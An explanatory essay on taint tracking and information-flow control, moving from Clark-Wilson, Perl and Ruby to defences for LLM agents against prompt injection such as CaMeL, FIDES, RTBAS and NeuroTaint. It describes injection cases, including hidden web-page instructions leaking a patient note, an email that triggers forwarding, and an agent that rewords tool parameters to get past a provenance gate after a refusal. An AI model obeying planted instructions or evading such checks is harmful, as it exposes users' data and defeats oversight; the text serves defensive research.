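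In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson based a different model on commercial practice of this kind. They divided data into constrained items, which the integrity rules protect, and unconstrained items, such as user input. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change a constrained item. Someone must first certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another, and separate checking procedures confirm that the data starts out valid.

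When an invoice arrives, a clerk enters its details into a procedure that compares them with the purchase order and the delivery record. The procedure either rejects the invoice or posts it to the ledger, where it becomes a constrained item. To be certified, the procedure must behave properly for every possible input, including a malicious one. This step upgrades the data from untrusted (U) to trusted (T), which joins alone can't do.

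The model also restricts who may run the upgrade. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, so a clerk might be allowed to enter invoices but not approve payments. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. These rules address insider fraud, most of which the system could not detect using labels based on where data came from, because it would treat an embezzling clerk as a trusted source.

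LOMAC's exceptions resemble Clark and Wilson's transformation procedures, but they lack the certification. LOMAC exempted `syslogd` from demotion because the system needed a log, and nobody had to show that `syslogd` handled every possible message safely. Clark and Wilson require much more work before a program is given the same freedom, and their guarantee depends on how well that work is done.

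### Perl's pattern matches

Programming languages made the upgrade much cheaper. Perl, a scripting language popular on the early web, had taint checks by 1989 for scripts that run with someone else's privileges, and in 1994 it gained a switch that turns them on for any script. In taint mode, Perl marks data from outside the program and stops if that data reaches an operation such as running a system command. To remove the mark, the programmer matches the data against a pattern and takes out the part that matched:

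```
$name =~ /^([A-Za-z ]+)$/ or die;
$clean = $1;
```

The first line stops the program unless the name consists entirely of letters and spaces. The parentheses capture the matching text, and the second line copies it into `$clean`, which Perl treats as trusted. The attack on the web shop fails here because it contains quotation marks. (So does a customer called O'Brien.)

Perl removes the mark whatever the pattern is. The pattern `/(.*)/s` matches any text, so a programmer who uses it gets the attacker's entire input back unmarked. Perl's documentation says that the mark is removed on the assumption that the programmer knew what he was doing when he wrote the pattern, and it warns against removing marks blindly. Like Clark and Wilson's model, Perl relies on a procedure to make input trusted, but it doesn't require that procedure to be certified.

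Taint checks also have to cover the sinks, but Perl's standard database library checked queries for tainted data only if the programmer turned on a separate setting. Netscape also added tainting to its browser in 1996, for data inside web pages' scripts, but shipped the feature switched off and required page authors to modify their scripts. No other browser maker adopted it.

### Why Ruby gave up taint

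Ruby, another scripting language, borrowed taint checking from Perl. Input was supposed to arrive marked, and a programmer who had checked or filtered a value called `untaint` on it to clear the mark. A global setting, `$SAFE`, controlled how strictly Ruby treated marked data. By 2013 the strictest level, 4, had almost no users. Maeda, in *Remove $SAFE*, reported that only one application relied on it, a diary program whose developer agreed to give up level 4.

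The rest of the mechanism followed six years later. Naruse, in *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust*, argued that it wasn't worth the effort of maintaining and had been involved in several security vulnerabilities. The most damaging evidence was a short test using Rack, the library through which most Ruby web applications receive their requests. The test showed that text from a visitor's web address was not tainted, so any program that relied on the marks would have trusted input from every visitor. Ruby therefore marked too little data, unlike the high-water mark, which had marked too much.

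Other maintainers added that joining two strings required Ruby to check both for taint and mark the result, which slowed programs down even if they didn't use the feature. One participant admitted using the marks to remember which objects his program had modified. Nobody in the discussion defended taint checking as a protection against attackers.

Ruby 2.7 removed taint checking. Saeloun's *Ruby 2.7 removes taint checking mechanism* (2020) explains that all objects count as untainted from that version on, and that `taint` and `untaint` only return the object, so that old programs keep running. The plan was to make `$SAFE` an ordinary variable in version 3.0 and delete the empty methods in 3.2. The cleanup required changes in about 25 code repositories.

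### Taint in compiled programs

Programmers who use Perl or Ruby can add a line that removes a mark. But security analysts often work with compiled programs written by other people, where the tracker has to follow individual bytes through machine instructions and nobody has said which results are safe. Much then depends on whether the tracker taints a trusted constant when the program uses a tainted number to look it up in a table.

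Schwartz and colleagues discuss `tcpdump`, a program that displays network traffic. It uses the first byte of each packet to choose a printing routine from a table, then jumps to that routine. If the tracker marks the table entry as tainted, it raises an alarm on almost every run because untrusted data controls a jump, even though the program is working as intended. If the tracker doesn't mark the entry, it can miss an attack in which someone supplies a number far outside the table and so picks a jump target from anywhere in memory. Marking too much is called overtainting, and marking too little is called undertainting.

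In 2009, Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos examined the stricter rule, which marks any value looked up using marked data. Tools for catching keyloggers, programs that secretly record what a user types, had adopted it because an operating system translates key presses into characters by looking them up in a table. Without the rule, the mark disappears before the first letter reaches a program. With the rule, Slowinska and Bos found that the mark spread to data unrelated to typing, which made innocent programs look like keyloggers.

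Taint can spread through the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its temporary values. The program finds these values through an address held in the processor. If that address becomes tainted, so does everything the program reads through it. Slowinska and Bos tried several ways to contain the spread, but most were impractical or stopped the tracker from detecting attacks. They concluded that tracking taint through addresses was fundamentally unsuitable for catching keyloggers automatically, though it might have some value against attacks that corrupt memory, depending on the processor and operating system.

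No rule for single instructions can solve Schwartz and colleagues' dilemma for every program, because the same lookup may be harmless in one program and an attack in another.

### The four responses and the supplier's email

Designers of these systems repeatedly used four responses: refuse the data, demote whatever reads it, exempt certain programs from the rule, or upgrade the data after a check. An email assistant has the same options when the supplier's email arrives.

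Under strict integrity, the assistant could not open the email. It could still move the meeting and return the budget, but it could not help the user with the supplier. Under the low-water mark, it could read the email but could then do neither of the other jobs. A LOMAC-style exemption would declare the assistant a trusted program. This is the riskiest of the four here, because `syslogd` only copies the messages it receives, whereas a language model may follow instructions in them.

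Upgrading the email would require a procedure that accepts or rejects it. Clark and Wilson could require such a procedure to be safe for every possible input because an invoice has a known form, with an amount, a date and an account number to check against other records. The only patterns anyone has for a letter in free-form English are ones that, like `/(.*)/s`, let everything through.

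## Does a taint label show real influence or only possible influence?

An assistant can't check a supplier's email the way a clerk checks an invoice, but it may not have to for two of the three jobs. The colleague, not the supplier, asked to move the meeting. If the supplier's email had no effect on the assistant's request to move it, the label U on that request is a false alarm, and a more precise tracker could let the request through.

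The join rule records only what could have influenced a result, which computer scientists call an over-approximation. If the tracker works correctly, T means that no untrusted source affected the result, while U means only that one might have. For example, x − x is labeled U when a stranger types in x, even though the result is always 0.

### Copying a value and choosing a branch

When a program copies untrusted data or computes with it, as the web shop did to build its query, the data influences the result through an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, the data decides which instructions run:

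```
move = False
if email.urgent: move = True
```

The stranger influences `move` without supplying its value, as with the web form that determined whether `name` became "Smith". A tracker that follows only copied data would label `move` T.

To count the condition as an input, as Denning's rules require, a tracker keeps a program-counter label, named after the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction. This label, written pc, is the join of the labels of all the conditions that the program is currently inside. When the program assigns an expression e to a variable b, the tracker sets

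label(b) = label(e) ⊔ pc.

Inside the branch above, pc is U, so `move` gets T ⊔ U = U. When the branch ends, pc returns to its earlier value.

A tracker that watches a single run still has a blind spot, because it can't relabel a variable in a branch that the program skips. Garby and colleagues demonstrate this on CaMeL, a defence that runs an agent's plan as a tracked program. Their example leaks a bank balance, using a trick that they trace back to Fenton and Denning. The same trick works for integrity:

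```
move = True
wait = True
if email.urgent: wait = False
if wait: move = False
if move: calendar.move_meeting()
```

| The email | `wait` after line 3 | `move` after line 4 | The meeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent | False, labeled U | True, labeled T | Moves |
| Not urgent | True, labeled T | False, labeled T | Stays |

The last line checks only `move`, which is labeled T in both runs even though the stranger decided whether the meeting moves. Denning and Denning's compiler avoids this mistake because it analyzes both branches before the program runs. That requires having the program in advance, which isn't possible for an agent that chooses each step as it goes.

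### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

A definition of real influence has to compare runs. Write P(t, u) for the trusted results of a program with trusted input t and untrusted input u. Noninterference requires

P(t, u) = P(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

A program passes the test if the trusted results stay the same whatever the stranger writes. The test covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones. The five-line program fails because changing the email from "not urgent" to "urgent" moves the meeting.

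A language model's output is partly random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of results rather than the results themselves. Their proof covers every program in their language, including agents that generate and run code. Like most such guarantees, it is termination-insensitive, meaning it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. This usually reveals very little, but they show how the leak can grow. CaMeL's checks run inside an ordinary retry loop that they don't cover. Each attempt reveals one bit, whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker who can keep the loop going can extract a whole secret.

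Explicit secrecy is a weaker guarantee. Take one run, write down the instructions it executed in order, and discard the conditions that led to them. What remains is a straight-line program. Explicit secrecy requires that the public results of this program don't depend on the secret inputs. For integrity, the corresponding requirement is that its trusted results don't depend on the untrusted inputs. When the email is urgent, the five-line program leaves this list:

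```
move = True
wait = True
wait = False
calendar.move_meeting()
```

The email does not appear in the list, so the run passes. Explicit secrecy forbids copying the protected data or computing with it, but allows the data to affect which steps the program takes. Because it allows this, the tracker needs no program-counter label and marks fewer results.

Ignoring control flow can be reasonable when tracking secrets, because one branch reveals at most one bit to someone watching which way it went, though a loop of branches can reveal much more. FIDES, the agent system that Costa and colleagues built, doesn't track secrets through control flow that depends on data. Ignoring control flow is a much worse choice for integrity, because prompt injection often works by influencing which action the agent chooses. An email can get an agent to delete its owner's calendar without contributing any text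 to the call that deletes it.

### Why language models are hard to track precisely

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) explains that all of a language model's inputs taint its output, because the model draws on its whole context through a mechanism called attention, and each token it produces becomes input for the next. Inside the model, a taint tracker has no assignments to follow and no branches to which it could attach a program-counter label.

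Changing one word of an email in a language model's context will usually shift the probability of the next token, if only in the sixth decimal place, so strict noninterference fails for almost any email. A finer label has to rest on a judgement that the influence was too small to matter, which requires a way to measure influence and a threshold.

The text of an output is poor evidence of whether an untrusted input really influenced it. In one case in *Ghost in the Agent*, a web page contains hidden instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in an analyst's language. The agent does so, and no phrase from the note appears in the memo. In another case, an email disguised as a policy update makes the agent forward later messages to an attacker. The forwarded messages contain none of the email's text, because the email influenced only the decision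 to forward them.

### Matching the text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that relies partly on matching text. The gate sits between an agent and its tools and records fingerprints of 12-character stretches of the material the agent reads. When the agent makes a call that crosses a protected boundary, the gate compares the outgoing fields with those fingerprints. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker can't influence it with persuasive text.

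The agent can still get past the gate by rewording a call. In one scenario, an agent was cleaning up a mailbox, and a planted memory file claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete messages permanently. The gate refused a call because of where its data came from. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the deletion tool, which was a harmless stand-in. This can happen even if the attacker doesn't know about the gate, because a model that retries in different words may get past it by accident.

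In six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, the gate also refused at least one call. Such tasks often consist of copying text, and the same paragraph may be acceptable in a colleague's file but a leak in an outgoing message. A match shows where the paragraph came from but not whether the user wanted it there.

Zhang and colleagues also designed the gate to undo common encodings such as base64 before comparing, but their evaluation didn't test this. Decoding would help the gate catch text that an attacker had encoded, but not text that had been paraphrased, because no procedure recovers the original wording from a paraphrase.

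### Reconstructing influence after the run

NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for meaning as well as matching text. It works on the log of a finished run. For each call to a sink, it collects the sources that could have reached the call and compares them with the call's arguments, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source when the agent read it.
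2. It measures how much of the wording overlaps.
3. It compares meanings, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats the comparison of meanings for small pieces of the source, in case a long page hides one relevant paragraph.

If none of these finds a link, NeuroTaint uses a second language model for a counterfactual test. The model receives the original history and a copy in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. It then assesses whether the agent would still have made the call with the altered history. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

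The same researchers wrote and labeled the 400 test scenarios, which covered 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influenced the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. A baseline derived from FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. False alarms are expected from over-approximation, but the misses are odd. The baseline found only 9 of the 15 scenarios where matching a planted marker was enough to reveal the flow. A context label that covers everything the agent has read should catch all of these, so the comparison probably understates what the join rule can detect.

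In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrase or being stored in memory had weakened the text's resemblance to the source. The other three got past the counterfactual question. The judge answers that question with an opinion about what the agent would have done, and nobody reruns the agent to check. The judge also reads the original history, including the attacker's text, so the attacker can address instructions to the judge.

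Removing sources one at a time can also miss real influence. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction on two web pages and the agent reads both. If the placeholder replaces either page, the other still triggers the call. The procedure therefore clears each page, because the agent would indeed have made the call without it. The procedure does work when the agent acts only if it reads both pages, since removing either one prevents the call.

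An auditor may find NeuroTaint quite useful even with 13 misses in 200. That rate would be much less acceptable if the system used NeuroTaint's verdict to decide whether a call could run, because each miss would wrongly certify a call as free of untrusted influence. An attacker could also keep rewording a message until it fell below the thresholds.

### Labels that measure an amount

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing hard labels with soft ones that record how much information an output contains about each labeled input, an approach known as quantitative information flow. The paper also suggests measuring how an agent's actions change when someone removes or alters an input, or tracing the influence through the model's internal workings. It offers these as research directions and doesn't test them.

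A graded label makes sense for secrets, because leaking one bit of a password is much better than leaking all of it, but it works badly for integrity. An attacker who decides whether an agent sends a bank statement supplies only one bit of information. A harmless summary of his sales brochure may contain hundreds, so a threshold that permits the summary would also permit the attack.

If each step of a task may carry a little untrusted influence, twenty steps may together carry a lot, so the system needs a running total as well as a limit for each step. The ordinary join avoids this problem because it marks a result as tainted if any input is tainted, regardless of the amount of influence.

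### Removing the text before the model answers

Siddiqui and colleagues, whose paper began this line of work on language models, also estimate influence, but the security of their method doesn't depend on the estimate being right. With two labels it works as follows:

1. The system runs the model on all the documents and gets an answer y.
2. It measures how well the model would have predicted y from the trusted documents alone.
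3. If the difference is small enough, it discards y, runs the model again on only the trusted documents, and labels the new answer T.
4. Otherwise, the answer keeps the label U.

The measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable and high when it doesn't. For a chosen tolerance λ, the system takes step 3 if

perplexity(y given trusted documents) − perplexity(y given all documents) ≤ λ.

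For example, a user asks how many people live in New York. A trusted source gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one around 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted source, so the system removes the untrusted one and regenerates the answer.

The new answer's label is correct because the untrusted document was masked before the model wrote the answer. If the estimate in step 2 is wrong, the answer may be poor or incomplete, but it still contains nothing from that document. By contrast, an auditor who wrongly decides that a document had no influence leaves the influence in place.

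Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models, which are now quite old, in two sizes.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial personal records: found exactly the sets of documents that suffice | 86% | 86% |
| News articles: improved the label where possible | 57% | 39% |
| Agent conversations: improved the label where possible | 85% | 95% |

In the first test, each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible subsets. Asking the model directly which documents had influenced it gave the right answer for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one. In the news test, the label could be improved for 647 of 3,465 questions. In 23% of the cases where the smaller model improved the label, the system had dropped an article that the answer needed.

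The agent test is closest to the email assistant, but it contained only 40 conversations. Improvement was possible in 20 of them, so the smaller model's 85% means 17 conversations. When the answer actually depended on the untrusted document, regenerating it without that document made it much less similar to the correct answer. The security guarantee holds in such cases, but the user gets a bad answer.

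In the email example, the system would remove the supplier's email, run the model again and get a request to move the meeting, this time labeled T. The supplier's email would keep its U label, since nobody has endorsed it. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the required label is known in advance, the system can skip the search and give the model only the permitted documents. The influence estimate is used only to predict whether the model can do without the other documents.

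### Masking at every step of an agent's work

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies masking throughout a task. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the agent's next action. The system joins their labels and masks everything whose label isn't at or below the joined label. The agent then proposes a tool call from what remains, and if the policy doesn't allow a call with that label, the system asks the user. Each new message also gets a label, so a later mask can remove text that the model wrote while reading a stranger's email.

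One version of the screener asks a language model which parts matter. The other uses a small model to measure how strongly the agent's draft output attends to each part, then passes these measurements to a trained classifier. Zhong and colleagues trained the classifier on 40 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. They also used AgentDojo for the main evaluation, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works.

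The evaluation ran GPT-4o on 629 combinations of a user's task and an attack, and the system skipped forbidden calls instead of asking anyone. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. The policy did not cover one attack because it was in text the user had written, which the labels treated as trusted. Under attack, the agent completed less than 1% fewer tasks with the language-model screener than with no defense, and 3% fewer with the attention screener. Without attacks, it completed 10% and 7.4% fewer, respectively. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the cost and time of each run.

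A separate privacy test shows how rough the estimates are. It compared the screeners' labels with human labels for the kinds of private information involved in each tool call. The language-model screener matched the human label exactly 70% of the time. The attention screener did so 57% of the time, no better than assuming that every call leaked every secret. Without the masking, estimates like these are too unreliable for security.

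### Who chooses the mask?

The screener reads the whole conversation, including the text it may decide to mask, so a stranger can influence its choice. Zhong and colleagues compare the screener's label to a program-counter label. But the choice of mask is like a condition in a program, and here untrusted data affects it. A strict program-counter rule would label everything that follows U, so masking would gain nothing.

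Zhong and colleagues argue that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security. This is nearly right when the only labels are T and U, because the mask then has just two settings. If the screener's label is T, the model receives all the trusted text and none of the untrusted text. If it is U, the model may receive everything, but it can't take a consequential action without approval. An attacker may be able to push the system from T to U but can't change what the model reads under T, so he mainly gains the power to block work. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can do this by adding distracting text that keeps the label from improving. Selective blocking can still do harm, for instance if an agent can place an order but not cancel it.

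The stranger can do more when labels list possible writers. Suppose the colleague asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the finance department writes that payment must stop. The supplier, who wants the money, sends an email that persuades the screener that only the colleague's message is relevant. The label is then {colleague}, so the system masks the other two emails and the assistant pays. A policy that refuses only what the supplier may have written would allow this, because the model read only trusted text, even though the supplier's email determined which trusted text it read.

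Using a language model as the screener makes this choice hard to defend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that when a model makes security decisions, it joins the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Nobody can state precisely what the model will decide, and attackers can write text to exploit its errors. Masking protects the agent from the stranger's words but does not protect the screener.

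One remedy is to choose the mask from the labels alone. Before deciding whether to pay, the system would remove everything the payment tool doesn't accept and keep the rest. It would remove the supplier's email, however persuasive, and keep the finance department's message. An older technique, secure multi-execution, works similarly, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as related to their own. It runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data allowed at that level, with dummy values in place of the rest. For an agent, this means more model calls, and someone must decide in advance which run may take which actions.

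Even a perfect mask can't help if the task depends on the untrusted text. AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack often involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. RTBAS completed 33% of them with the attention screener and 22% with the language-model screener, even without an attack. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe and would ask the user to confirm them. The user with three emails has the same problem if she also wants to answer the supplier. The assistant can't write the reply with his letter masked, unless it can handle the letter without reading it.

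## Can an agent use untrusted data without tainting its own decisions?

An AI assistant can use untrusted text without tainting its decisions if the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, never receives that text. Researchers call this isolation. The planner refers to the text by a name, and ordinary software moves the text around, much as a secretary can forward a sealed letter without knowing what it says. Because the planner's context contains only trusted text, its label stays at T, and so do the labels on the planner's decisions.

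### Two models and a controller

The pattern comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work among three components:

- The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that it may go rogue at any moment.
- The controller is an ordinary program that runs the tools, stores their results in variables and passes text to the quarantined model.

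Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the model only that name. The model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model has received only the variable names for the email and summary.

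The summary must be kept from the privileged model too, because a planted instruction could make the quarantined model repeat it in the summary. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories. He also called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

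### Forwarding three emails unread

Costa and colleagues use variables in the same way and work through several tasks call by call. In the simplest, the agent sends the three newest emails to someone as a Slack message. Suppose the user wants hers sent to her deputy. The tool returns the three emails as one batch, which is labeled U because it includes the supplier's email.

| Agent | Call | Decision | Arguments | Planner's context afterwards |
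| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | `read_emails(number=3)` | T | number: T | U |
| Ordinary | `send_message(to="deputy", message="Hi, could we…")` | U | to: U, message: U | U |
| Isolated | `read_emails(number=3)` | T | number: T | T |
| Isolated | `send_message(to="deputy", message=#read_emails_0)` | T | to: T, message: U | T |

In the ordinary agent, even the recipient gets the label U, although the user named her deputy herself.

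In the isolated agent, `#read_emails_0` is the name of a variable. Just before the call runs, the software replaces the name with the emails, which bring their own label with them. One call can therefore combine a trusted decision with an untrusted argument. (The tool's confirmation that it sent the message also gets U, so the planner doesn't see that text either.)

The strict rule for consequential actions requires T on the decision and every argument, so it would still block this call. Isolation helps only if the policy treats the arguments separately. For sending messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring T on the decision and the recipient while allowing U on the message. The supplier then can't cause a message to be sent or choose who gets it. He controls only the part of the message that the user asked to forward.

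### Summarising them first

If the deputy would rather have a summary, some model has to read the emails. The planner gives the job to a quarantined model, which it calls like any other tool:

| Call | Decision | Arguments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_emails(number=3)` | T | number: T | `#read_emails_0`, labeled U |
| `query_llm(prompt="Summarise these", input=#read_emails_0)` | T | prompt: T, input: U | `#query_llm_0`, labeled U |
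| `send_message(to="deputy", message=#query_llm_0)` | T | to: T, message: U | A confirmation, labeled U |

The policy allows the second call despite its untrusted input because a model without tools can only answer. The final call has the same labels as before, so the policy allows it too.

The planner could instead open `#read_emails_0` and write the summary itself. Its context label would then rise to U, and its decision to send the message would be labeled U too.

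### CaMeL writes the program first

The untrusted argument in both tasks was the body of a message, but it could also be the recipient. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this gap in his pattern. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The plan might look like this:

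```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")                    # U
address = quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)  # U
title   = quarantined("Which document?", notes)         # U
file    = fetch_document(title)                         # U
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent then makes the calls the user wanted, in the right order, but sends the document to the attacker.

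The DeepMind paper proposes CaMeL, in which a planner writes the whole program from the user's request alone, in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each variable's value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` can require a trusted recipient. Here `address` comes from the notes, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that text reaching the quarantined model can't carry instructions back to the planner and can only change the value of a variable.

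Writing the program first can also protect the user's privacy. The company that hosts the planner sees only the user's request. If the quarantined model is small enough to run on the user's own computer, her mail never has to leave it.

A checker can also test the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite-state machine and test it against rules such as "never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted". If the program breaks a rule, the checker rejects it before any tool is called and returns the offending path so that the planner can try again. Because the checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

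### FIDES hides only what would taint the planner

CaMeL's planner sees no tool results at all, not even trusted ones. FIDES, from Costa and colleagues, is more selective. When a result with label ℓ arrives and the planner's context has label c, FIDES applies this rule:

- If ℓ ⊑ c, the planner reads the result. The context label doesn't change, because c ⊔ ℓ = c.
- Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a new variable and shows the planner only its name. The context label again stays at c.

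FIDES applies the rule to each part of a result separately. Of the three emails, the planner reads the colleague's and the finance department's in full, but sees only a name in place of the supplier's. It can then move the meeting and return the budget, and both decisions and all their arguments are labeled T, assuming the budget file is itself trusted.

A stranger still has some influence over what the planner receives. If he sends three emails in a row, they become the three newest, the colleague's request drops off the list, and the meeting doesn't move, even though none of his text reaches the planner.

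Hiding also depends on correct labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, which hides untrusted results by default. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its output as trusted and public, so the planner reads it directly. Developers can also switch hiding off and rely on the policy checks alone, which is simpler to debug and doesn't need a second model. The first untrusted result then taints the context as usual.

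### When the next step depends on the email

The user originally asked the assistant to do whatever her emails call for. A planner that sees only a name for the supplier's email, and not its text, can't know what that email calls for.

Costa and colleagues make this limit precise. A task consists of a user's request, a list of tools, and a set D of possible starting states of the data, such as all the mailboxes the user might have. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, where an action is a tool call or the final answer. The task is data independent if

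⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the mailbox contains, and data dependent otherwise. Forwarding three emails is data independent, provided that the variable `#read_emails_0` counts as the same argument whatever the emails say.

A planner that hides every result from its model can reliably complete only data-independent tasks. Suppose the model is deterministic. It receives the same request and variable names for every d, so it always produces the same sequence of actions π. If π solves the task for every d, then π belongs to every S(d), the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is d. The intersection of these sets is therefore not empty, so the task is data independent.

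Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. Every solution creates an event if the emails contain a request, and none does if they don't. No sequence works in both cases, so no planner of this kind can do the task. Adding a quarantined model doesn't change that as long as its answer also goes into a variable.

Hiding the emails from the planner protects its decision but also limits it. The decision deserves the label T because it would have been the same whatever the emails said, which means it can't respond to them. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand and classed 5% of the office tasks as data dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

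CaMeL can handle some of these tasks because its programs may contain branches:

```
if quarantined("Does this ask for a meeting?", email):
    create_event(quarantined("Extract the details", email))
```

The email can't add a step to this program, but its contents determine whether the second line runs. A tracker with a program-counter label therefore marks the call U. Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL applying this kind of check to secrets: it blocks sending an email from inside a branch that depends on a bank balance. The branch moves the decision from the planner to the program, but the stranger still influences it. The planner also has to write the program in advance to cover everything an email might call for, which nobody can fully list.

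FIDES can let the planner see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, but this is a deliberate exception to the label rule.

### Giving the email to a subagent

Answering the supplier might take several steps, such as reading his email, looking up his order and drafting a reply. A quarantined model without tools can't look anything up, and in Microsoft's release it can answer only one prompt at a time.

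*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead uses a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task. The agents act by writing Haskell programs. An existing library called LIO gives each computation a current label, which rises as the computation reads data. LIO's `toLabeled` function runs the subagent with a separate current label and returns its result sealed, with a label attached. The parent agent can pass the sealed result to a tool without opening it.

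| Step | Parent's label | Subagent's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parent starts a subagent to answer the supplier | T | T |
| The subagent reads his email | T | U |
| The subagent looks up his order | T | U |
| The subagent tries to forward the bank statement, and the tool refuses | T | U |
| The subagent returns a sealed draft, labeled U | T | Finished |
| The parent sends the draft to the supplier's address in the user's contacts | T | |
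| The parent moves the meeting | T | |

The subagent keeps its tools, but each tool checks the current label before it acts. Looking up an order is harmless enough to allow under U, but sending out a bank statement is not. A parent can give its subagent a stricter policy but not a looser one. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a complete takeover of a subagent by replacing its task with the attacker's text. With the policies on, the attacks failed in all 735 runs for each of four models.

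The subagent can respond to the email's contents, which a planner that hides the email can't do. But its decisions carry U, so it can take only actions that the policy permits for untrusted agents.

The restrictions also have to start early enough. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares agents that give up their ability to send messages at different points in a task:

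- An agent that reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up sending can leak the secret in between.
- An agent that gives up sending after the email but before reading the secret can still leak whatever was in its memory when it started.
- An agent that gives up sending before it reads the email can't leak through that tool, however the model behaves.

Dongol's machine-checked proofs assume that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call. They also cover only leaks, so they don't apply to an attack that makes the agent delete a calendar. In LIO, reading the data itself raises the label, so the restriction takes effect as soon as the data is read.

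Isolation may not need a special architecture with one model that has tools and another that has none, since subagents can also provide it. Garby and colleagues make the same argument and consider the fixed split in CaMeL and FIDES unnecessarily rigid. Their agent language instead provides two operations. `fork` runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, and `clear` empties the conversation. A programmer can combine these with ordinary labels to build a quarantined model, a subagent, or something in between.

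### The answer can be false

Isolation protects the planner's decisions, but the quarantined model's answer can still be false. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the three emails could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. Since the quarantined model reads all three emails together, the supplier's email could also make it report that the finance department no longer needs the budget. In Dongol's model of the dual-model pattern, the attacker chooses the answer, which may depend on everything in the query, including secrets. A summary sent back to the supplier could therefore contain figures from the finance department's email.

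With a separate query for each email, the three summaries would carry the labels T, T and U, and the supplier could falsify only the summary of his own email.

The user is also exposed. Costa and colleagues treat replies to her as harmless, so FIDES shows her untrusted text without a policy check. Willison points out that such text can include a picture whose web address contains private data, so that displaying the picture sends the data to the attacker. It can also persuade the user to copy encoded text and paste it into a website. He would therefore let assistants show links and pictures only from approved addresses.

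A stricter policy could require T on every argument, including the message body. That would keep false summaries from reaching the deputy, but it would also block both forwarding tasks.

### Judging the content

Some tasks require an agent to form an opinion about untrusted text. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. The paper includes a claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and the agent scores it too highly. The paper contains no command, and the agent makes only the tool calls that the user wanted.

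Qu and colleagues define the property that fails here. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its verdict. Let δ be any addition to the data that doesn't change the correct verdict, such as a sentence of self-praise. Judgement integrity requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such δ,

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the addition. Noninterference would be much too strong here, because it would forbid the verdict from depending on the paper at all.

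Labels can't enforce this condition, since δ arrives in the same document as d and has the same label. Isolation can't enforce it either, because the model that gives the verdict has to read the evidence. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL fully controls which tool calls an agent makes and where data flows, but doesn't protect the agent's judgement.

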